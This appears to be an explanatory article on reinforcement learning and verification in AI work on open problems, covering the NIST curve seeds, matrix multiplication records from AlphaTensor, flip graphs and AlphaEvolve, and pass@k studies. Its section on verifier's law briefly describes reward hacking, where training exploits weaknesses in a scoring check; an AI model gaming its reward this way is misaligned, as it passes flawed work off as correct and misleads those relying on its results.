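# Reinforcement learning on open problems: whether AI systems discover new results, and how such results are checked

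## Why finding a solution and checking it are different problems

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting the system so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Its best-known early successes were in games. In the 2020s, researchers also applied it to open problems, which are questions in mathematics, computing and the natural sciences that nobody has answered yet.

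The rules of chess determine who won, so a chess program can collect millions of reliable scores. An open problem has no known answer to compare a proposed solution against, so someone or something has to judge each one. That judgment lets the system learn and gives other people a reason to believe the solution.

### Training by prediction and training by reward

Most recent systems begin as language models, which developers first train on existing text by next-token prediction. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. This reduces the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities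 equal the frequencies in the text. The model that results from this stage is called a base model.

A base model is trained to predict text, so a perfect predictor would reproduce the mistakes in that text. If 99 in 100 written attempts at a kind of problem make the same mistake, a perfect predictor makes that mistake 99 times in 100. A base model can still produce sentences that nobody has written, and some of those may be both true and new, but the training objective doesn't reward truth as such.

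In RL, the model becomes a policy, a rule that gives each possible attempt a probability. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) summarizes the method as interaction, feedback and refinement. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a problem and one is correct. The correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, so the average reward is 1/8. A simple training rule changes the probability of each attempt in proportion to the attempt's reward minus this average, which is +7/8 for the correct attempt and −1/8 for each wrong one. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the policy doesn't change.

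This rule doesn't refer to existing text, so a correct argument earns the full reward even if no human ever wrote it down. RL can therefore, in principle, go beyond the training text. But the rule can only reinforce attempts that the policy already makes occasionally, and how far it takes a model beyond its base model is an empirical question.

In reinforcement learning, the reward can come from a verifier, which is any procedure that judges a proposed solution, such as a formula, a test suite, an expert's review or a laboratory experiment. Researchers call a reward verifiable when an automatic verifier computes it without relying on human opinion.

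### Hard to find, quick to confirm

Sudoku is the usual example of why verifiable rewards are attractive. A player solving a hard puzzle has to try digits, run into contradictions and back up. Checking a finished grid takes the same short time however long the search took, because a reader only has to confirm that the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes each contain the digits 1 to 9 and that the grid matches the printed clues.

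A real case from October 2026 is similar. Many of the digital signatures that protect websites and software use elliptic curves, equations of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b in which the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime. John D. Cook, a consultant, explains in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026) that nearly every value of b should give a secure curve, but that somebody could in principle engineer a weak one. NIST, the US standards institute, published a set of curves in 2000. The designers produced each b by running a "seed", a string of 160 bits, through a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can control the output. This prevents anyone from picking b directly, but someone could still try many seeds and keep a convenient one. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied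 the seeds without explanation, and Cook points out that the same agency had put a backdoor into another standard.

According to the best available account, Jerry Solinas of the NSA had hashed a joke, something like "Jerry deserves a raise", and then forgotten the wording. Solinas tried every similar phrase he could think of, but none worked, and he died in 2023. That year the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a prize for the answer in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* and noted that testing one more guess takes almost no computation. Even so, nobody came up with the right guess for three years.

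Then an employee of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude. In *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, Faridi (2026) reports that the employee did not mention the joke phrase and that the model needed less than 30 minutes. In *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, Owen (2026) explains that Claude tested whether the seeds came from the kind of random-number generator that shipped with 1990s programming tools. In some seeds the top bit of every 32-bit word was zero, which would happen by chance about once in 5,810 times, and one standard generator of the period produces exactly that pattern. Such generators can also be run backwards, so Claude worked back from the seeds to starting values that were clock readings from 1997 and 1998.

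Confirming this takes a few lines of code. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, independently rewrote the procedure and got the published seeds. For P-256, the most widely used curve, the procedure starts the generator with the number 871696354, the clock reading for 16 August 1997 at 01:52:34, and reads its output 20 bytes at a time. The 1,842nd block is the published seed.

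All five of the NIST seeds in question match, which is far too unlikely to be a coincidence. Two years contain about 2²⁶ seconds, and allowing 2¹³ blocks for each second gives about 2³⁹ combinations to try. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, so the chance that any of these combinations would produce a given seed by accident is about 1 in 2¹²¹.

The match shows where the seeds came from, but it doesn't by itself rule out the tampering people had worried about. It doesn't explain why the designers passed over some usable candidates. Block 876 of the same run would also have given a valid curve, and Valsorda found no good reason for the omission. To rule out tampering, he argued that choosing freely among timestamps and early candidates would have given the NSA barely 30 bits of freedom, while the one concrete technique that critics had described needed 70.

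### One object, or every case

The seeds were quick to confirm because the claim was about a single object that anyone could produce and inspect. Many mathematical claims cover infinitely many cases, and confirming them requires a different kind of evidence.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one list of n complex numbers into another. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) states that if the Jacobian determinant of such a map, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is the same non-zero constant everywhere, then the conjecture says the map has an inverse. If the conjecture had been true, mathematicians would have needed a proof that covered every such map, because examples alone could not have established it. It was false, and in July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 had resolved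 it. A single counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, and a sceptic can check one by multiplying out the determinant to see that it is a non-zero constant, then evaluating the map at two different points to see that it gives the same output.

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found two attacks on cryptographic systems, one of which took longer to check than to find. The first is against HAWK, a candidate for a US standard on digital signatures, and it lowers the expected number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The second speeds up the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, by a factor of 200 to 800. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the HAWK attack was much easier to verify because researchers could run it from end to end. Nobody can run the AES attack, which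 would require encrypting 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so the evidence for it is a written analysis. The model took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers who were not specialists in cryptography then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

Mathematicians can make a claim about every case as checkable as a sudoku grid by writing its proof in a formal language, and Lean is the best-known tool for this. Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. An author first writes the statement, for instance `theorem add_comm (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a`, which asserts that the order of addition does not matter for any two natural numbers, and then writes the proof as code. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems, many of which come from Mathlib, a large library that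 human reviewers maintain. A finite proof can cover infinitely many cases, and the result of the check does not depend on who or what wrote the proof. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians meant, so a serious audit of a Lean proof has to check that too.

### Verifier's law and the case against it

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned the gap between finding and checking into a prediction. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He names five conditions that make a task verifiable:

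1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

A fast, accurate check lets a system learn more because it allows many small adjustments, each based on reliable feedback. Checking speed is a practical constraint even in mathematics. In the theorem-proving experiments in *RLVP* (2026), the hardware produced a proof step in milliseconds, then waited seconds for the proof kernel to check it.

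The fifth condition, a continuous reward, is especially important for open problems. Factoring a 2,048-bit number into two primes fully meets the first four conditions, because multiplication checks any answer instantly and without error. But a guess that is wrong by one digit scores zero, just as a random guess does, and a policy that only guesses factors would never receive a reward to learn from. Wei suggests averaging right-or-wrong scores over many examples to get a continuous reward. This works for a large set of problems if the model can already solve some of them, but when there is only one problem and no attempt solves it, the average is also zero.

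Wei's evidence is that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks. He adds that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions. This weakens the inference considerably, because there are few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. The second half of the law is also hard to refute, because a defender can always say that an unsolved checkable problem will be solved later or has no solution.

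Wei does not claim that checking is always easier than finding. One of his own examples is a novel diet, which takes a sentence to propose and years to test. Other people do hold the general view, and they often cite computer science to support it. The class NP consists, roughly, of the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and most experts believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) draws the same parallel and describes RL with verifiable rewards as a way of exploiting it. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it cannot show that checking is easier than finding in general.

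Outside that class, checking a solution can be harder than finding one. It is easy to write a one-line computer program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

A good reply to this example is that someone who orders a program that stops can also ask for a proof that it does, and reject anything unclear. Checking becomes easy again because whoever proposes the solution has to make it easy to check. This works less well when a solution looks clear but is wrong. Software security has many such cases. Confirming a reported hole in a program is usually quick, but confirming that the program has no holes means covering every input an attacker might try.

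The reply seems right for mathematics, where one can insist on a proof. The worry about misleading solutions is more serious when the only evidence is a finite set of tests, and RL makes it worse. Training raises the probability of whatever scores well, so over thousands of rounds it acts as a search for any weakness in the scoring. Getting a high score through such a weakness instead of by doing the task is called reward hacking, and it does not require any intention to deceive.

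### What a good verifier lets through

Even without reward hacking, nearly all the solutions accepted by a highly accurate verifier can be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that many practical checks are more reliable when they reject a solution than when they accept one. A program that fails a test is almost certainly wrong, but one that passes every test may still be wrong on an untested input. A wrong solution that the verifier passes is called a false acceptance.

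Suppose a system proposes 1,000,000 candidate solutions to a problem, and 100 of them are correct. The verifier accepts every correct candidate and only 1 in 1,000 of the wrong ones, so it is right about 99.9% of the time. It therefore accepts all 100 correct candidates and about 1,000 wrong ones, which means that only about 9% of the candidates it accepts are correct.

Now make the problem harder, so that only 1 candidate in 1,000,000 is correct, and leave the verifier as it was.

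| Correct candidates | True solutions accepted | False solutions accepted | Share of accepted results that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | about 1,000 | 0.1% |

If a fraction p of candidates is correct and the verifier passes a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted candidates that are correct is p / (p + (1 − p)f). This share depends on the size of f relative to p, not on the number of candidates, so producing more of them does not raise it. For 90% of accepted candidates to be correct, the verifier could pass only about 1 wrong candidate in 90,000 in the easier case, and about 1 in 9 million in the harder one. Harder problems therefore need stricter checks, and open problems are presumably among the harder ones.

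A second, equally strict check would cut the 1,000 false acceptances to about one if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. But checks often share mistakes. For example, two test suites written by the same programmer are likely to miss the same unusual input.

The same arithmetic applies during training. If the model is rewarded whenever the verifier accepts an attempt, then at the start of the easier example ten of every eleven rewarded attempts are wrong. If those errors share a pattern the model can learn, further training makes them more frequent and p falls. A kernel that checks every step is therefore a better source of reward than a test suite that is usually right.

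### What the training contributed

An AI system can reach a correct new result even if RL contributed little to it. A frozen model, one whose weights do not change while it works, may succeed simply by making many attempts. Drawing N independent attempts and keeping the best is called best-of-N. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, written pass@k, is about 1 − e^(−pk), the formula used in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. If p is 1 in 10,000, this chance is 63% after 10,000 attempts and 99% after 50,000. According to the paper, only a verifier can then pick out the correct attempt.

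Developers can use RL before a model starts on an open problem or while it works on one. In the first case, they train the model on many problems that have known answers or automatic tests, then freeze its weights and set it to work on the open problem. The training improves the model's general skill, perhaps raising p from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000, so that a success takes a hundredth as many attempts on average. In the second case, they run RL on the open problem itself, a form of test-time training in which the weights change in response to the model's attempts. This abandons a usual standard of machine learning, that a system should do well on problems it has not trained on. Wei observes that the standard does not matter for a valuable unsolved problem, because the training task is also the test and the system does not need to solve any other problem.

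People also contribute, and it is easy to misjudge how much. In the AES work, the model first reported that there was nothing to find. A researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting, and the model then rebuilt its set-up to look for new ideas. Anthropic counts three more substantive messages over the next three days, mostly telling the model not to settle for an easier target. The effort used a billion output tokens and cost roughly $100,000. Earlier training, a long search, money and a persistent researcher all went into the attack, and the finished result does not show how much each mattered.

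A correct result may not be new. A proof checker will accept a valid proof even if it was published decades ago in an obscure journal, so novelty has to be checked separately.

Every case therefore raises three questions: what the reward measured, how anyone established that the result was correct and new, and how much of the result came from reinforcement learning rather than from search, scale or human guidance.

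## Matrix multiplication: a trained game player, then a search with a frozen language model

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and neural networks and scientific programs multiply matrices constantly. The open question is how few multiplications of single numbers are enough to multiply matrices of a given size. Researchers have worked on this question with RL, with a frozen language model and with random searches that involve no learning. They can check the results of all three with the same algebra.

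### Strassen's seven multiplications

The schoolbook method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices A and B combines each row of A with each column of B. The top right entry of the result, for example, is c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the method uses eight in total.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. These are the identities as Perminov (2026) gives them in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices*:

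| The seven products | The four entries of the result |
| --- | --- |
| m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ |
| m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅ |
| m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ |
| m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ |
| m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | |
| m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | |
| m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | |

These formulas seem hard to think of, but checking them takes only school algebra. Multiplying out m₃ + m₅ gives a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the standard formula for c₁₂. The longest case, c₁₁, expands to twelve terms, of which ten cancel.

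Strassen's method saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions where the schoolbook method needs 4. When the entries are single numbers, the extra additions and subtractions outweigh the saved multiplication. The method helps with larger matrices because its identities never swap the order of an a and a b, so each letter can stand for a block of a larger matrix, and the method can multiply the blocks in the same way. Two 1,024×1,024 matrices can be split in half ten times, so multiplying them takes 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) multiplications instead of 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion). For 4×4 matrices, two rounds take 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

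Mathematicians have proved that multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes at least seven multiplications. For 4×4 matrices, the best known method of this kind used 49 multiplications until 2022.

### AlphaTensor and the game of reaching zero

A computer search needs a way to represent every possible scheme of this kind. For 2×2 matrices, a 4×4×4 grid has one cell for each combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the result. A cell contains 1 if the schoolbook formula adds the product of those entries of A and B to that entry of the result, and 0 otherwise. This grid is called the matrix multiplication tensor, and it contains eight 1s.

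Each multiplication in a scheme corresponds to a simpler grid called a rank-one term, built from three lists of numbers, u, v and w. The lists u and v give the combinations of entries of A and B to multiply, and w gives the places where the scheme adds or subtracts the product. Each cell of the term, written u ⊗ v ⊗ w, is the product of one number from each list. In Strassen's scheme, m₅ uses a₁₁, a₁₂ and b₂₂, and it is added to c₁₂ and subtracted from c₁₁, so its term has four non-zero cells.

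A scheme is correct exactly when its terms add up to the matrix multiplication tensor in every cell. This gives 64 equations for 2×2 matrices and 4,096 for 4×4 matrices, which a computer can check almost instantly. Finding a small set of terms that satisfies them is much harder.

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search into a single-player game. The game starts from the matrix multiplication tensor. In each move, the player chooses u, v and w, and the program subtracts the resulting term from the tensor. When every entry is zero, the subtracted terms form a correct scheme, and the number of moves is the number of multiplications.

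Each move earns a reward of −1, so shorter games score better. A game that hits the move limit before reaching zero gets an extra penalty, based on an upper bound on the number of terms still needed. This gives the player some credit for coming close, a continuous reward that a plain right-or-wrong check lacks. A game that reaches zero proves that its scheme works, so the program can accept a wrong scheme only if it has a bug.

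In most of the interesting cases, the game offers more than 10¹² possible moves at each step, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. The team's system, AlphaTensor, adapted AlphaZero, an earlier program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaTensor's neural network takes the current grid and returns probabilities for the next move and an estimate of the score still to come. A tree search uses both to try many continuations before each move. Training then raises the probability of the moves that the search ranked highly and adjusts the score estimates toward the games' final results.

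AlphaTensor also learned from synthetic examples. Splitting a grid into a few terms is hard, but it is easy to add up randomly chosen terms to make a grid with a known solution. The team made 5 million such pairs of grids and solutions, and trained the network to reproduce the solutions while it also learned from its own games. They also rewrote each target in about 100,000 equivalent coordinate systems, because a good scheme in any of them converts into a good scheme for the original problem.

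Google DeepMind (2022), which built the system, reports that training began without any knowledge of existing matrix multiplication algorithms. Training also used no human text. People supplied much of the setup, including the game, the symmetries built into the network and the list of allowed coefficients, which for ordinary arithmetic was −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Training took about a week, with 64 processor cores updating the network and 1,600 programs playing games.

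AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's scheme and the best known scheme for 3×3 matrices, which uses 23 multiplications. It also set several records, including a scheme that multiplies a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix in 76 multiplications, down from 80. Its most famous result was a scheme for 4×4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2.

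Modulo 2, the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. If a scheme produces an unwanted term twice, the two copies cancel. The scheme is therefore correct modulo 2 but wrong in ordinary arithmetic, where the two copies leave an error. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 essentially different 4×4 schemes with 49 multiplications and none with 48.

In another experiment, the team added the measured running time on a particular chip to the reward. The resulting 4×4 schemes ran faster on that chip than two rounds of Strassen's method, although they used the same number of multiplications and more additions. Most records in this field concern only the number of multiplications, which does not by itself determine how fast a program runs.

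### Random walks that learn nothing

Three days after Fawzi and colleagues' AlphaTensor paper appeared, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) responded with results from a combinatorial search in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z_2^{5×5} Is Still Not the End*. The letters in the title are the initials of AlphaTensor's inventors. Kauers and Moosbauer presented a 47-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices modulo 2 that differed from AlphaTensor's, and a scheme for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 that used 95 multiplications, one fewer than AlphaTensor's 96. Fawzi and colleagues had written that AlphaTensor could handle a much larger space of algorithms than human or combinatorial search could reach.

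They explained their method two months later. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, start from a scheme that is already correct, such as the schoolbook method, and keep changing it in ways that cannot make it wrong. If two terms share a factor u, the program can replace them using the identity

u ⊗ v ⊗ w + u ⊗ v′ ⊗ w′ = u ⊗ (v + v′) ⊗ w + u ⊗ v′ ⊗ (w′ − w).

This is a "flip". It leaves the number of multiplications unchanged but produces a different scheme. Now and then, a series of flips produces two terms that share two factors, and these merge into one:

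u ⊗ v ⊗ w + u ⊗ v ⊗ w′ = u ⊗ v ⊗ (w + w′).

Each merger of this kind saves a multiplication. The program chooses its flips at random and takes a merger whenever one is available. It uses no neural network or training, and it can take 100 million steps within minutes using almost no memory. For 3×3 matrices, more than 95% of walks of 10 million steps reduce the schoolbook method's 27 multiplications to the record of 23. For larger matrices, the program collects 20,000 schemes with the same number of multiplications and uses them as starting points for the next lower count.

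Kauers and Moosbauer tried every format with sides of up to five. Starting from the schoolbook algorithm, the walks matched or beat the existing record in all but one format. The table compares some of the results with AlphaTensor's.

| Matrices | Arithmetic | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Random walks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | modulo 2 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
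| 4×4 by 4×5 | any | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | any | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | any | 98 | 98 | 97 |

The exception is the record of 95 multiplications for 5×5 matrices modulo 2. The walks got no lower than 97 when they started from the schoolbook method, but reached 95 "within seconds" when they started from AlphaTensor's scheme, so that record combines a trained system with an untrained one. AlphaTensor may also have helped with the 4×4 case by showing that 47 multiplications were possible, although the walk started from the schoolbook method, which uses 64.

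Kauers and Moosbauer also tested whether their 47-multiplication schemes could work outside arithmetic modulo 2. They looked for corrections to the coefficients that would make a scheme hold modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on, until they could recover a scheme for ordinary numbers. They had more than 100,000 schemes, and all of them failed at the first step, modulo 4. So none of them can be obtained by reducing a scheme with integer coefficients modulo 2, although a 47-multiplication scheme of some other kind could still exist.

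### AlphaEvolve

In 2025 Google DeepMind returned to the problem with a very different system. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, used two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, to rewrite computer programs. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that the models may change and writes a function that scores the output. The system then repeats a loop:

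1. It draws a "parent" program from a database, along with other earlier programs that may suggest ideas.
2. It puts these programs into a prompt with their scores and an instruction to improve the parent.
3. A language model answers with an edit, which gives a passage of the existing code and the text that should replace it.
4. The system applies the edit, runs the new program and scores it.
5. It stores promising programs in the database, where they can become parents in later rounds.

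The database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps programs that differ from one another, so that the search does not settle too early on one approach. No step in the loop changes the weights of the language models, so all the progress is stored in the database. A good score only makes a program more likely to appear in a later prompt, whereas in RL it would change the policy itself.

For matrix multiplication, the models edited a program that searches for schemes by numerical optimization, rather than writing the schemes directly. The program starts from random values for u, v and w and adjusts them little by little until the terms nearly add up to the right tensor. The system scored each version by the lowest number of multiplications it reached and by the share of random starts that got there. The second measure matters because it can improve long before the record does.

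A nearly correct scheme would be useless, so the evaluation rounds every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number, which allows an exact check. The best search programs came from substantial edits. In one example, 15 successive changes added random noise, a penalty for coefficients far from whole or half numbers, and a new schedule for limiting large values.

AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix formats. The most prominent result was a scheme that multiplies 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. It also works for real matrices, although its intermediate steps use complex numbers. Whether this is the first improvement in 56 years depends on which schemes count. Novikov and colleagues note that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but those methods don't compete with Strassen's because they can't be applied recursively to larger matrices.

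### The records after 48

Within about a month, Dumas and Pernet showed that the complex numbers were unnecessary. Their paper, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), gives a change of coordinates that turns AlphaEvolve's scheme into one with only rational coefficients. The new scheme works in any arithmetic that allows division by 2. This excludes arithmetic modulo 2, where AlphaTensor's 47 multiplications remain the record.

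The original rational version needed 315 additions, subtractions and scalings besides its 48 multiplications. In October 2026, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues reduced the 315 to 204 in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*. The best comparable version of Strassen's method for 4×4 matrices uses 49 multiplications and 156 other operations, so the new scheme has an advantage only when the matrices are large enough for many rounds of recursion.

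The next step would be a scheme with 47 multiplications for complex numbers. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, lists this as an unsolved problem in *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*. It considers 48 unlikely to be the minimum, but warns that someone might find the answer with more computing power alone and learn no mathematics from it.

Flip graphs have also continued to produce records. Jakob Moosbauer and Michael Poole searched them for symmetric schemes and found one that multiplies 5×5 matrices with 93 multiplications, a result that *AlphaEvolve* only matched. *Consequences of the Moosbauer-Poole Algorithms* (2025) then used their schemes as starting points to improve several rectangular formats. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (March 2026) reported a new scheme for multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×10 matrix. It is one of only 29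 schemes, out of the 680 that the project tracks, that beat Strassen's method at the same size.

The 3×3 case shows how hard it is to interpret a failure. AlphaTensor, the random walks and AlphaEvolve all stopped at 23 multiplications, a number known since 1976. Perminov reports a recent proof that 23 is the minimum modulo 2, which implies that no scheme with integer coefficients can use fewer. AlphaTensor was restricted to integers, so it could not have improved on 23. If fractions are allowed, the minimum could still be 21 or 22.

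Claims of novelty are fairly easy to check because several researchers maintain public catalogues of the best known scheme for each format. A scheme with a lower count than the catalogue's is new, at least as far as the experts know. Two schemes with the same count need a further check, since they may be the same scheme in different coordinates. Perminov showed that his 62,029 schemes for 3×3 matrices are all different by comparing the ranks of their coefficient matrices, which stay the same when the coordinates change.

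### From one problem to 67

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems that ask for the best possible object, such as the densest packing of certain shapes. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them, improved on it in about 20%, and fell short on the rest. They suspect that many of the constructions it only matched are already the best possible. Some of the improvements are very small. For example, on a problem of Paul Erdős about how evenly the differences between two halves of a set of whole numbers can be spread, AlphaEvolve lowered the best bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Its bounds have since become a baseline for newer systems.

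Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner ran a larger test of AlphaEvolve, on 67 problems, in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). The mathematician Yang-Hui He counts progress on 23 of them, about a third, in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026), a survey of AI in mathematics. On the other 44, AlphaEvolve either matched the best known answer or did worse, and his count does not separate the two.

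The success rate applies only to problems that suit the method. Each one needs an automatic score, and in the 67-problem study a person usually wrote the code to compute it. Writing that code can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months adjusting their goals and scoring rules, and often discovered a missing constraint only after seeing the first results. Selection also favours any program that exploits a gap in the scoring code, just as RL would.

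The search that found the 48-multiplication scheme started from a simple program, but for some other matrix formats Novikov and colleagues got better results by building their own ideas into the starting code.

### Whether the records needed reinforcement learning

RL clearly contributed to AlphaTensor's results. Fawzi and colleagues found that combining RL with training on artificial examples worked much better than using either alone. AlphaTensor is therefore good evidence that RL can produce new and correct mathematics without learning from any human text.

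AlphaTensor's results are much weaker evidence that the problem required RL. Starting from the schoolbook method, the random walks reached 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, and they beat AlphaTensor in two other formats. If AlphaTensor had been the only system tried, its records would have seemed to show how much learning contributed.

AlphaEvolve's improvement from 49 to 48 multiplications may owe as much to a wider choice of coefficients as to its language models. Its scheme uses complex coefficients. AlphaTensor could not have produced such a scheme with any amount of training, because in ordinary arithmetic it could use only whole numbers between −2 and 2.

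Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performed better with stronger language models. These models were frozen during the search, but their earlier training may have included RL on other problems. AlphaEvolve therefore shows that a system can set a record without RL on the problem itself, but it doesn't show how much earlier RL had improved its models. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after RL, with the same verifier and the same number of attempts.

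## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning takes a model beyond its base model

Since 2025, several research groups have compared language models before and after reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with known answers, and they disagree about what the training adds. Some hold that RL with verifiable rewards only makes a model more likely to produce solutions that its base model already produced occasionally, while others hold that it can also give a model abilities that its base model lacked. If the first view is right, the base model could make the same discoveries given enough attempts and a good verifier, and RL would only reduce the number of attempts needed.

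### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers compare a base model with its RL-trained version using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, with k rising into the hundreds or thousands. Single-attempt scores can't settle the question, because both sides of the debate expect RL to raise them. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A base model that catches up with the RL-trained model at large k could already solve the problems, only less often.

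Nobody knows p in advance, and a single run of k attempts gives only a yes or a no. A steadier method is to draw a larger number of attempts, n, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. With four attempts, one of them correct, there are C(4, 2) = 6 possible pairs, and C(3, 2) = 3 of them miss the correct attempt, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

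The order of these averages can reverse as k grows. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 2% of its attempts and another in 30%, and that after RL these rates are 0% and 80%.

| Attempts (k) | Base model, average pass@k | RL-trained model, average pass@k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 40% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The RL-trained model does better than its base model with up to six attempts and worse with seven or more. Training made it far more reliable on one problem but left it unable to solve the other.

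### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the first side in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion weights and a Llama model of 8 billion with versions that other developers had trained by RL. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a US competition. They ran similar comparisons on programming tasks and questions about images. The largest k was between 128 and 1,024, depending on the benchmark.

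With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models did better. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, one of the mathematics benchmarks, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

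Yue and colleagues also trained a model and tested it during training. After 450 steps of RL on competition problems, pass@1 on similar problems held back for testing had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%. They concluded that current RL methods do not take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. They attributed this limit to the methods, not to RL itself, and suggested better exploration, larger training runs and repeated interaction with an environment as possible ways to overcome it.

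RL does not always lower pass@256. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on the benchmark MATH500, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at pass@256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). Their better-supported finding is that RL more than doubled pass@1 on this benchmark while barely changing pass@256.

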